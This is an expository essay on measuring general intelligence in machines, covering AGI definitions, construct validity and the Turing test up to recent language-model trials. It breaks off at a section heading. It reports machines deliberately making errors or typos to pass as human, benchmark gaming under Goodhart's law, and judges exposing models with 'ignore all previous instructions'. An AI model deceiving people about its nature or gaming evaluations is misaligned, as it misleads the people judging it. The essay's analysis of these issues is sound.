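# Measuring general intelligence: economic usefulness, the Turing test and tests of ability

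## What is meant by general intelligence, and what makes a measure of it good?

General intelligence is the ability to handle a wide range of problems, including unfamiliar ones, rather than skill at one kind of task. Psychologists have tried to measure it in people for more than a century, and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have aimed to match it since the 1950s. A machine with general intelligence at or above the human level is called artificial general intelligence, or AGI, although definitions differ on the rest. How to recognize such a machine is now a practical question. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, said that AGI may have arrived or become imminent with its new model, Astra. Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years earlier, while by others AI systems still lack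 essential faculties.

A system that does only one thing is narrow rather than general. In 2026 the AI policy researcher Helen Toner gave the examples of programs that recognize zip codes, detect credit card fraud or filter spam. Generality is separate from how well a system performs. A pocket calculator outdoes every human at arithmetic and can do nothing else, whereas the first large language models, which learned to predict the next word of a text, were barely articulate but could attempt almost any topic. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that AGI therefore arrived with language. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness disagrees, because he thinks a truly intelligent system could reason without first reading the whole internet. They differ over whether a machine has to be general in the range of problems it handles or in how it learns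 to handle them.

Proposals for measuring general intelligence in machines fall into three groups. In Turing-style tests, which derive from the imitation game that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge decides whether a machine resembles or equals a human. Economic definitions and work tests are based on paid work. OpenAI, for example, defines AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Tests of ability use problems that exercise particular mental faculties. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten of these faculties, including memory, attention, reasoning and social cognition.

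### Origin of the term

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), a paper about arms races by Mark Gubrud, a researcher at the University of Maryland. Gubrud feared that automated factories would let rival states build enormous arsenals within days. He used the term for systems that equal or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can take the place of human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They need not be conscious, as long as they can replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine, flying an airplane or planning a battle.

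The phrase spread from a book on machines with broad abilities that the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing around 2002. They wanted a better title than "Real AI". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel recalls asking friends for suggestions and getting "artificial general intelligence" from Shane Legg, a former employee. Burnell and colleagues, with Legg among them, date the exchange to 2001 and add that Legg did not know of Gubrud's paper. The obvious alternative was "strong AI", but that implied that existing systems were weak, which seemed unfair to a chess champion like Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used it for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel also liked the echo of the g factor, the statistical factor behind much of the correlation between people's scores on different mental tests. He had a reservation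 about "general", because every real system is better at some problems than at others, so he regarded generality as a matter of degree.

The book's own definition called for some self-understanding and self-control, the ability to solve varied problems in varied contexts, and the ability to learn to solve problems unknown when the system was built. It did not mention jobs. The term thus has two origins, one emphasizing the replacement of human labor and the other emphasizing learning and versatility, and current definitions still divide in roughly the same way.

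### Constructs, proxies and validity

Intelligence is a construct, meaning a property that people infer from behaviour because they cannot observe it directly. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl worked out the theory of how to test for such properties, and the paper remains the standard starting point.

Physical fitness, like general intelligence, is hard to measure directly, so a coach times a group of people running a mile and a half. The running time is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for a property that is hard to measure. Whether it is a good proxy depends on several things.

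One quality of a good measure is reliability, which the California State Personnel Board's *Summary of the Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* defines as the consistency of measurements when testers repeat the procedure. Running tests can be very reliable. In *Effectiveness of Prolonged Application of Super High-Intensity Continuous Training*, a case study of professional athletes, the distance each person covered in 12 minutes had a test-retest reliability above 0.96, where 1 would be perfect consistency. When a score depends on someone's opinion, such as a judge's rating of a conversation or a piece of work, different judges must also agree. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats this agreement, called inter-rater reliability, as a basic requirement for testing AI systems.

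A reliable test can still fail to measure what it is meant to measure. Criterion validity is the degree to which a score predicts an outcome outside the test. For running tests of fitness, the usual criterion is maximal oxygen uptake, which physiologists measure in a laboratory while the subject exercises to exhaustion. Mayorga-Vega, Bocanegra-Parrilla and colleagues (2016), in *Criterion-Related Validity of the Distance- and Time-Based Walk/Run Field Tests*, pooled 123 studies and compared 15 tests. The best was performance over a mile and a half, with an estimated correlation of 0.79 with oxygen uptake, and the weakest had a correlation of 0.42. The square of 0.79 is about 0.62, so even the best test leaves more than a third of the variation in oxygen uptake unexplained. The researchers warn that a running score is only an estimate of fitness.

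No single criterion is fully adequate for intelligence, just as oxygen uptake is not the whole of fitness, since someone with excellent lungs may be unable to lift a suitcase. Testers in this position have to consider construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is supposed to measure. Cronbach and Meehl explain how to assess it. Suppose scores on a questionnaire correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The questionnaire might measure proneness to anxiety, or it might measure academic ambition. If the scores also correlate with friends' ratings of tenseness and with an established anxiety scale, but not with social class or career aims, anxiety is the better explanation. Psychologists call the agreement with related measures convergent evidence and the lack of correlation with unrelated ones discriminant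 evidence. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) applies both ideas to 56 AI benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks on which developers compare models.

People can come to trust a proxy more than the criterion that first justified it. They first trusted thermometers because the readings agreed with what felt hot to the touch, and later trusted them over touch because the readings were more consistent and fitted a theory of heat. Similarly, psychologists at first valued the Binet intelligence scale because children's scores tended to match their teachers' opinions. By 1955, if three teachers called a child with an IQ of 135 stupid, Cronbach and Meehl would question the child's study habits or the teachers' judgment before they doubted the test. Measurement of machine intelligence could likewise start from a human judge's impression of a machine, or an employer's willingness to pay for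 its work, and later use better measures to correct them. But a new measure would have to fit a body of other evidence, and in AI that evidence is often thin. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity. Almost half of the definitions they gave for what they measured were contested, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. One of the review's examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score on it would therefore not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

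Using a measure to hand out rewards can also make the measure worse. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart's Law* quotes this wording from Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about examination performance in 1997. Suppose inspectors judge a school by testing its pupils on forty of the thousands of words they should know. While nobody prepares for the test, the score is a fair estimate of vocabulary. Once the school's funding depends on the score, teachers drill the forty words, and scores go up while the pupils' vocabulary hardly grows. AI developers are tempted to do the same with any well-known benchmark, and they can also do it by accident, because published test questions end up in the text on which models train.

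### Three claims about usefulness

People who measure AI by paid work may be claiming that economic usefulness is what intelligence means, that it is evidence of intelligence, or that it matters more than intelligence. With the coach's runners, the first claim is like saying that fitness is nothing more than a fast mile and a half, and the second is like saying that a fast time is a sign of fitness. The third is like the view of a fire department, which might not care about fitness or running times, only about whether recruits can carry a hose up the stairs.

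The definition of intelligence as usefulness faces counterexamples. A mathematician who retires loses a salary but is no less intelligent, and a translator does not become less intelligent when demand for translation falls. A defender can reply that the definition only stipulates what "AGI" means and leaves the everyday concept of intelligence alone, but the choice of stipulation still needs a justification. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, so any definition of it takes a position on what is worth doing. Defining AGI by economically valuable work assumes that other kinds of work count for less.

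The claim that usefulness is evidence of intelligence needs the kind of argument Cronbach and Meehl described. Its defender must show that machines which do useful work also do well on other signs of general ability, and must rule out rival explanations, such as a large collection of narrow skills. According to *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, excellent results on one type of task, such as an IQ test, do not justify assumptions about abilities beyond it, and isolated errors do not prove that general intelligence is lacking. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* reports a more generous argument, that no single test settles the matter but evidence accumulates, and that people credit one another with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models now provide. This comparison depends largely on whether the same evidence should carry the same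 weight for people and machines. Different mental abilities tend to go together in people, so a short conversation or a good record at work supports a guess about their other abilities, but it has to be shown separately that abilities go together in machines.

Someone who thinks usefulness matters more than intelligence has to defend those priorities but doesn't need a theory of intelligence to do so. Cronbach and Meehl also allow that when a test is a sample of the work itself, the behavior in the test may be an end in itself. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a related reason for caring less about AGI. In the Berkman Klein Center's (2025) summary, they hold that AGI is not a clear or actionable threshold and that the effects of AI will depend on its long-term spread through society. That would also limit what people can learn from work tests, since a machine may be able to do a job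 years before employers let it. A more basic difficulty is that employers want to know how a system will handle work nobody has yet tried it on, and, as Cronbach and Meehl pointed out, predictions about new situations have to rely on constructs of some generality. A person who cares only about usefulness may therefore still need a measure of something like intelligence.

### Whether the term names anything

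The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared AGI to the Bay Area as the destination of a drive. From far away the name is enough to steer by, and the travelers need to settle on an exact destination only near the end of the trip. *Disagreement on AGI Suggests It's Near* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, had made a similar comparison with a holiday in New York, where everyone can agree to buy plane tickets and argue about Brooklyn or Broadway later. The post inferred that AGI must be close because people disagree about it so much. But as one reader objected, people also disagree about what the Second Coming will look like, so disagreement about something does not show that it is close.

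Toner gives a better reason than disagreement alone for thinking that the term is no longer useful. Machines have a jagged profile, far above people in some areas and far below them in others, so they satisfy some definitions long before others. A system might do most paid work and still be slow to pick up new skills. If machines had progressed evenly, from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, they would have met all the rival definitions at about the same time. Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud" of a concept, useful to point at from a distance but misleading from inside, and would rather name particular milestones, such as the full automation of AI research or AI that is as adaptable as humans. People can also agree on a definition and still disagree about whether a system meets it. Around the start of 2026, the commentator Dean Ball held that Claude Opus 4.5 met OpenAI's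 definition of AGI, and Ajeya Cotra disagreed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor thinks the term "general intelligence" has never referred to anything real. In October 2025 Vallor compared it with phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off, and with the aether, which light was once thought to travel through. In the abstract of a 2026 talk at the Santa Fe Institute, Vallor urged scientists to help remove the concept from research and policy, and to ask which capabilities people and the planet need and do not already have. The psychologist Alison Gopnik offers some support in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. Gopnik says there can be trade-offs between cognitive abilities. For example, young children's fast-changing minds make them flexible learners but poor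 planners. If such trade-offs are common, no system could be the best at everything, but one could still be good enough at everything to match an adult human, which is all that most definitions of AGI require.

4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term*, a blog post replying to Vallor, accepts the comparison with phlogiston as far as science goes but defends AGI as a description of a product. "Word processor" is not a scientific category, yet everyone knows what one is, and word processors changed office work without doing everything a secretary did. AGI could similarly be a machine that does enough intellectual tasks well enough that people use it instead of hiring someone. This definition survives Vallor's objection because it does not depend on any general ability behind the work. For the same reason, meeting it would not show that a machine was intelligent.

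## What did Turing propose, and would passing his test show intelligence?

Alan Turing also wanted to replace a vague question with a practical one. His *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) opens with the question "Can machines think?", which people could answer only after agreeing on what "machine" and "think" mean. If they took the meanings from ordinary usage, Turing wrote, the answer would have to come from something like a Gallup poll, which he thought absurd. Later in the paper he called the question "too meaningless to deserve discussion". He replaced it with a question about a game.

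### The imitation game

The game begins as a party game for a man, a woman and an interrogator, who stays in a separate room. The interrogator knows the other two only as X and Y and has to work out which is the woman. They type their answers so that the interrogator can't hear their voices. The man tries to make the interrogator choose wrongly. Asked about his hair, he might reply that it is shingled and that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator, and Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth. Insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can type the same thing. Turing then imagined a machine taking the man's part, and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before.

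Turing's wording leaves some doubt about what the machine has to imitate. *Turing Test Considered Harmful* (Hayes and Ford, 1995) takes it literally, so that the machine pretends to be a woman and the judge looks only for differences between women and men, never suspecting that one player is a machine. On the usual reading, the machine pretends to be a human being and the judge knows this. Turing's other remarks favor the usual reading. When he restates the question later in the paper, the machine's opponent is a man, and his sample questions ask for a sonnet, a sum and a chess move. In a 1952 BBC discussion, quoted in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (Shieber, 2007), he said the machine "has to pretend to be a man". In that version a jury judges many times and sometimes deals with a real man, so the jury can't answer "machine" every time without thinking.

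Turing saw two advantages in typed conversation. It separates intellectual abilities from physical ones, which is useful because nobody would think a machine more intelligent for having artificial skin. It also allows questions about almost any field of human activity.

Turing's well-known prediction sets a lower standard than the game itself. He believed that in about fifty years computers with about 10^9 binary digits (125 megabytes) of storage would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes of questioning. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, so the interrogator could still do better than chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* separates this forecast from the test, in which the length of the conversation and the percentage can be adjusted. Turing also expected that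 by the end of the century people would speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted".

### The objections Turing answered

Turing replied to nine objections, some of them briefly. One was that thinking belongs to an immortal soul, which God gave only to humans. Turing answered that this would limit God's power to give a soul to an elephant or a machine. Another came from people who hoped that machines could not think because the consequences would be dreadful. He offered them consolation instead of a refutation. He took the objection from telepathy more seriously, because he believed the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming, and he suggested putting the players in a telepathy-proof room.

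A more technical objection came from mathematical logic. Results by Kurt Gödel and by Turing himself imply that any given digital computer will fail to answer some questions correctly. Turing replied that nobody had proved human minds free of such limits, and that a person who defeats one machine with such a question has not defeated all machines. Other critics pointed out that the nervous system varies continuously, while a digital computer moves between separate states. Turing thought that a judge could not exploit this difference. For example, a digital computer imitating an analog one could answer a question about the value of pi by choosing among 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16 with suitable probabilities. Another argument was that people cannot be machines because no set of rules covers everything a person should do. Turing answered that rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light,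 differ from the laws of nature that govern a body, and that nobody had searched long enough to conclude that human behavior has no such laws.

The objection from consciousness bears more directly on what the test can show. In a 1949 lecture, Professor Jefferson said that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing replied that, taken to its extreme, this view would leave each person unsure whether anyone else thinks, and that people avoid the problem by following a polite convention that everyone thinks. He compared the game to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in Shakespeare's line, and the candidate answers that it would not scan.

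Other critics listed things a machine would never do, such as fall in love, enjoy strawberries and cream, or make mistakes. Turing thought they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, each of which had a very limited purpose. Some thought perfect arithmetic would reveal the machine, and he replied that the machine would make mistakes on purpose. His sample conversation may include one. Asked to add 34957 and 70764, the player pauses about 30 seconds and answers 105621, which is 100 too low.

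Ada Lovelace wrote in the nineteenth century that Charles Babbage's planned computer, the Analytical Engine, had "no pretensions to originate anything". Turing answered that machines often surprised him. He also proposed building a learning machine by writing a program to simulate a child's mind and then educating it. But he admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for his view, and that the only satisfactory support would come from waiting until the end of the twentieth century and doing the experiment.

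### Definition, sufficient condition or evidence

Readers have disagreed about what would follow if a machine passed. Some take passing as the definition of intelligence. According to *Why The Turing Test is AI's Biggest Blind Alley*, the change of name from "imitation game" to "Turing test" shows how early people read the paper this way, although Turing had intended less. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), points out that such a definition makes the test infallible, so it would be absurd to ask whether a machine that failed might still be intelligent. Yet Turing himself raised this possibility. He granted that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and he called this objection "a very strong one". He answered only that it need not trouble anyone if a machine can play well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of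 Philosophy gives the example of a machine that refuses on moral grounds to lie, and so would lose as soon as the judge asked whether it was a machine.

Turing's answer fits better with the view that passing the test is sufficient for intelligence but not necessary. Even this view needs some refinement, because a single pass doesn't strictly guarantee intelligence. A monkey hitting typewriter keys at random has a minute chance of producing an hour of good conversation.

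Moor (1976), in *An analysis of the turing test*, treated a pass as good inductive evidence of thinking, which further evidence could outweigh. On this view the conversation is a proxy for thinking, and researchers still have to show its construct validity. Moor also explained why we can't entirely drop the question of whether machines can think. If that question is too meaningless to discuss, he observed in a passage that Shieber quotes, it is hard to see how anyone could judge whether the game is a good replacement for it.

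In a 1978 reply to Moor, Stalker argued that a machine's following a particular computational procedure would explain a pass better than intelligence would. Moor responded that intelligence explains it at least as well. The two explanations may not compete, since following the right procedure might be what makes a machine intelligent, as the right brain activity does for a person. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* objects instead that, on Moor's reading, people learn nothing about intelligence from the test except that success indicates it. This objection matters more to a philosopher than to a tester, who can use a measure without a full theory of what it measures.

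### Block's lookup table

Block set out to show that a machine could pass the test without being intelligent. One weakness was that human judges can mistake a simple program for an intelligent one. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s, imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words and turning the user's own sentences into questions. If someone typed that their father was afraid of everybody, the program might ask what else came to mind when they thought of their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Judges can also reject an intelligent machine because its style is mechanical.

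Block therefore strengthened the test before criticizing it. He removed the judge and assumed for the sake of argument that someone could define what makes a reply sensible. Under his version, a machine would count as intelligent if it had the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks.

Block then described a machine with this capacity and no intelligence. In his thought experiment, a huge team lists every conversation that two people could type in an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. To give that side a consistent personality, the team might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. The machine stores the list. When a judge types the first sentence, the machine finds all the conversations that start with it, picks one at random and types the second sentence. After the judge's next remark, it finds the conversations that match all three sentences so far, picks one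 and types the fourth, and so on until the hour is up. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that the credit for any clever pun it makes belongs to the programmer who thought of it.

Block did not think that the intelligence of every program belongs to its programmers. If engineers gave a machine general methods of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as children's intelligence is their own and not their parents'. He compared the table, by contrast, to a person who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The brilliance of the games is no evidence that the person copying the moves is brilliant. Block also did not think that a mind must work like a human one. He held that Martians with very different mental processes could be intelligent, and claimed only that some ways of producing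 behavior are too simple to count as intelligence.

The example also shows why it matters that general intelligence includes the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. The programmers have prepared the machine for every remark a judge could type, so no question is unfamiliar to it, even though it seems to cope with questions that nobody has ever asked.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's failing is in its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. One difference in behavior is that the machine has nothing left to say when the hour is over. Block answered that people have limits too, and that no human could pass a test lasting five hundred years. The programmers could also prepare a longer list for a longer test.

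### How large the table would be

The online essay *GAZP vs. GLUT* estimates the size of a lookup table for a short conversation in Basic English, a simplified English of 850 words. Twenty remarks of ten words each contain 200 words, and each word has 850 possibilities, so there are 850^200 possible sequences, or about 7.6 × 10^585.

This is too many, because most of the sequences are gibberish and the machine needs only one reply to each thing the judge might say. A more careful estimate uses Shieber's figure of about five bits of information per English word, which is equivalent to choosing each word from 2^5, or 32, equally likely possibilities. The judge types 100 words in the same conversation, so the table would still have to cover about 32^100, or 3 × 10^150, possible inputs. For an hour's conversation, Block estimated 10^1500, assuming a hundred sentences with 10^15 meaningful possibilities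 for each.

Shieber compared such numbers with how much information the universe could hold. He first assumed that every region about 10^-35 meters across, the smallest scale at which physics allows information to be stored, could hold one bit. With a generous allowance for error, that gives 10^200 bits for the part of the universe that could affect a given place. A more recent principle, which limits the information in a region by its surface area, lowers the total to about 10^120 bits, too few to hold even the table for the 200-word conversation.

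Using the higher figure, Shieber calculated that about 140 words would be enough to defeat the machine, less than a minute of conversation at normal speaking speed. He counted both players' words. If only the judge's words count, the conversation must be about twice as long, which is still under two minutes. Even if the estimate of the universe's capacity were too low by a factor of 10^1000, the judge would need only about 800 words.

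### Whether Shieber's reply succeeds

A machine might still do well on the questions it happened to get and be unable to answer most others. Shieber addressed this by borrowing the idea of an interactive proof from computer science, in which someone checks a claim by asking randomly chosen questions. Each correct answer makes it less likely that the other party is just lucky. Suppose a machine counts as having a general capacity for conversation if it can respond sensibly in at least half of all possible conversations. Judges try it on *k* conversations chosen at random, and it responds sensibly in 75% of them. The probability that a machine without the capacity would do this well is at most about e^(−*k*/16), which is roughly 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and 1 in 10^27 for 1,000. A machine that passes can therefore handle a large share of all possible conversations, and since it cannot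 have stored them all, it must be producing its replies in some more compact way.

This argument does not save the Turing test as a definition of intelligence, and Shieber concedes that Block is right in principle. Block was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, so his machine only has to be logically possible, even if it could not fit in the universe. Block also speculated that matter might be infinitely divisible, so that the whole table could fit into a space the size of a head. Shieber answers that the surface-area limit applies however finely matter divides.

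If the test is treated as a source of evidence, the reply succeeds against a complete table. Someone who questions a real machine for a few minutes, on any subject they like, need not worry that it is looking up every answer. But other unintelligent machines might do well, such as one that Block suggested, which combines a smaller table with tricks like ELIZA's. It might match ordinary people, who misread questions, get bored and wander off the subject. Shieber's calculation would rule it out only if judges drew their questions from the whole range of possible conversations, but real judges are likely to ask many of the same things, such as where the other player lives. A pass is therefore strong evidence of general ability if the judges ask long and varied questions, but much weaker evidence if they make small talk.

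Shieber acknowledges that he has defeated only Block's argument and that another argument against the test might succeed. Ruling out a lookup table shows that a machine generates its replies, but does not show that it does so intelligently.

### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a person who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The person follows the rules to match and combine characters, and passes back answers that seem to come from a fluent speaker. Searle argued that the person understands no Chinese, and that neither does a computer running a program, because it too only manipulates symbols according to rules. Some critics replied that the person is one part of a system, and that the whole system understands. Searle answered that the person could memorize the rule book and still not understand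 Chinese. Shieber thinks the argument relies on an article of faith, that no system which merely manipulates symbols could be intelligent, and calls it "too woolly to argue against".

The Chinese room concerns understanding more than ability, because Searle assumes that the room answers as well as a Chinese speaker. The room would therefore score the same as a person who understands Chinese on any test of what it can do in the language, including an exam or a paid translation job. If general intelligence is a matter of ability, someone could accept Searle's conclusion and still regard a sufficiently versatile room as intelligent. Someone who thinks intelligence requires understanding has the same reason to doubt every test of ability, so Searle's argument gives them no reason to prefer work tests to conversation.

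### Human experience

French (1990), in *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, accepted that a machine which passed the test would be intelligent, but argued that the test detects only a human kind of intelligence. He imagined an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot agree on a definition of flight, so they decide to certify a machine as flying only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Anything that passes can fly, but helicopters, jets and hummingbirds all fail.

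French thought that a judge could expose a machine by asking what he called subcognitive questions, which draw on unconscious associations. Before the test, the judge asks a sample of people to rate various things on a scale from 0 to 10. One example is "Rate dry leaves as hiding places". No definition of dry leaves mentions hiding, but people know that children can hide in a pile of them, and French guessed that people might rate them 4. Another example is how plausible "Flugblogs" would be as the name of a breakfast cereal. The judge then puts the same questions to the two players, and the one whose ratings are closer to the sample's average is almost certainly the human.

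French argues that banning such questions would not help, because any question that tests analogy or categorization depends on the same associations. The body also affects these associations. A being with eyes on its knees would experience bicycles and crowded hallways differently, and the difference would show in its answers.

French went further in *Peeking behind the screen* (2000), where he claimed that no computer could pass a rigorous test unless it had experienced the world as humans have. Turney disputed this in 2001 with a program that counted how often words occurred together in 350 million web pages, and claimed that it could find human-like answers to French's questions. *Why co-occurrence information alone is not sufficient to answer subcognitive questions* replied that the program failed even on simple ones, because it could not take account of context or how concepts are related.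 Language models learn much more from text than such counts, and some have since passed versions of the test without experiencing the world as humans have. This does not refute French's claim about a rigorous test unless the judges asked questions like his, but it weakens the case that human experience is needed. It does not affect his point about what the test measures, because a machine could fail on such questions and still be better than people at solving unfamiliar problems.

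### Deception and degrees of success

Hayes and Ford object that a machine has to win by deceit. It must hide any inhuman talents, manage the impression it makes and defend itself against suspicion, so researchers who aimed at the test would end up building "an artificial con artist". They cite the Loebner competition, where programs try to pass as human. One winner sometimes mistyped a word on purpose and then corrected it at human typing speed. The deliberate arithmetic errors Turing described are a similar trick.

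Deceiving an alert judge for a long time may well take intelligence, because the machine has to predict what the judge will find suspicious. But adding typing errors takes very little intelligence, and it can raise a machine's score without making the machine better at solving problems. This is a flaw in construct validity, because the score partly reflects whether and how well the machine pretends to be human.

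Hayes and Ford also criticize the test as an experiment, because it succeeds when the judge fails to find a difference. If a judge cannot tell the players apart, the machine may be very good or the judge may not have asked the right questions. People also judge differently as they become used to machines. Judges at the Loebner competition recognized many programs at the first hint of ELIZA, and some took a woman for a machine because she wrote long, informative and well-written paragraphs.

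Their complaint that the test cannot measure partial success is less convincing, because Turing's prediction was a percentage, and testers can record how often a machine fools its judges and for how long. But a higher percentage shows that a machine resembles people more closely in conversation, which does not necessarily mean it is better at solving problems.

Hayes and Ford compare the test to early attempts at flight that copied birds. Engineers made rapid progress once they stopped imitating feathers and flapping and worked separately on lift, stability and control. The resulting airplanes fly faster and higher than any bird, though they cannot land on a branch. Many programs are likewise useful because they are unlike people. A calculator might do better in the imitation game if it took 30 seconds over a sum and got it wrong, but it would be less useful.

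## How have machines done on the Turing test and on the tests meant to replace it?

Programs made little headway with the Turing test for most of its history. Weizenbaum did not build ELIZA to take it, and the first chatbot to face something similar was Parry, which imitated a person with paranoia. In 1972 doctors read transcripts and judged whether each conversation was with a person or a program. According to *The Imitation Game According To Turing* (Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues, 2025), they found this difficult. The character probably helped Parry, because people expect evasive or hostile answers from someone with paranoia and do not take them as signs of a machine.

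In 1991 Hugh Loebner founded the annual Loebner Prize competition. At first judges talked to one partner at a time, about a single topic the partner had chosen, and ranked the partners by how human they seemed. The best program each year won a bronze medal and a few thousand dollars. The organizers later added a silver medal, worth $25,000, for a program that convinced half the judges it was human. They had originally offered $100,000 for passing the text test, but they changed this to a test that also involved a robot body, because some chatbots were getting better at the text test without showing any capacity for thought. The last competition took place in 2019, and no program ever won the silver medal or the $100,000.

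In 2014 the University of Reading held a competition to mark sixty years since Turing's death, and announced that a computer had passed the test for the first time. The program, Eugene Goostman, posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy. The Daily Dot reported that it had tricked the judges 33% of the time in five-minute conversations, above the pass mark of 30%. The organizers took the pass mark from Turing's forecast that judges would be right no more than 70% of the time, which was not his definition of success. The character was also convenient, since judges may forgive a foreign child for odd English and gaps in knowledge.

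Language models did much better. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes an online game in which more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with either a person or a language model. Players identified their partner correctly 68% of the time overall, but only 60% of the time when it was a machine. In a 2024 experiment by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges took GPT-4 for a human in 54% of five-minute conversations. Jones and Bergen called this a pass, but the same judges took real people for human 67% of the time. When judges meet one partner at a time, a score of 50% does not show that the machine seems as human as a person does, because judges may tend to call everyone human or everyone a machine.

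### A machine and a person side by side

A three-party test avoids this problem, because the judge has to choose between a person and a machine. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports one such test with 126 psychology undergraduates at UC San Diego and a repeat with 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Jones and Bergen released these results in 2025, and the journal PNAS published the full study in May 2026.

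Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw two chat windows side by side and had five minutes to question both witnesses. The machines delayed their replies, with longer delays for longer messages, so that their speed would not reveal them as machines. Jones and Bergen analyzed 1,023 games, with a median length of eight messages over 4.2 minutes.

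Some models received only a minimal prompt, which told them to convince the judge that they were human and supplied background such as recent news. Others also received a persona, with instructions to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The table gives each machine's win rate, the share of games in which the judge chose it as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both groups |
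|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The judges recognized ELIZA in most games, so they were not simply guessing. Some judges mistook ELIZA for the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. The undergraduates did better than the Prolific participants, perhaps because they could ask about campus slang or places to have lunch, but they still chose GPT-4.5 over a fellow student in 69% of games.

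Judges asked little that would test general ability. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about opinions, emotions, humor or experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge and reasoning in only 12%. The reasons they gave most often for their verdicts were the witness's style of writing and the flow of the conversation. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or used tricks such as telling the witness to ignore all previous instructions. Judges also tended to be right when they chose a witness as human because it did not know something. Shieber's argument that a pass is evidence of a general capacity depends on judges asking a wide range of questions, which these judges mostly did not do.

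### Why 73% is an odd result

If judges cannot tell a machine from a person, the machine should win about half of its games. GPT-4.5 won 73%, which means that judges were noticing a difference between the witnesses but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. Reversing all their verdicts would have correctly identified the machine in 73% of games. Strictly speaking, then, GPT-4.5 was distinguishable from people, and LLaMa-3.1's 56% is closer to what a perfect imitation would score.

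Jones and Bergen explain the result by saying that judges compare each witness with their own ideas of a human and an AI. A machine can seem more like a judge's idea of a human, and less like their idea of an AI, than a real person does, especially if only the machine has been told to act like a slangy 19-year-old. Jones and Bergen add that some people seem more human than others, so a machine might be more convincing than most people, just as it might write better poems than most. This reasonably defends the result as a measure of how human a machine seems. If the test measured intelligence, the result would imply that GPT-4.5 was more intelligent than the students it beat, which nobody would conclude from a few minutes of chat. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

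The persona points to the same conclusion. It doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, from 36% to 73%, without changing what the model had learned in training. If the score measured general intelligence, a few lines about slang and shyness should not have had such a large effect. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some instructions, and that a model with no prompt would fail trivially, by admitting that it is an AI. They are right that the persona does not invalidate the pass, since the model needs the ability to play the part. But the minimal prompt also included the instruction to seem human, and the model did not figure out how. Bergen himself distinguishes between being able to appear human and being able to figure out what that would take.

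### Longer and stricter tests

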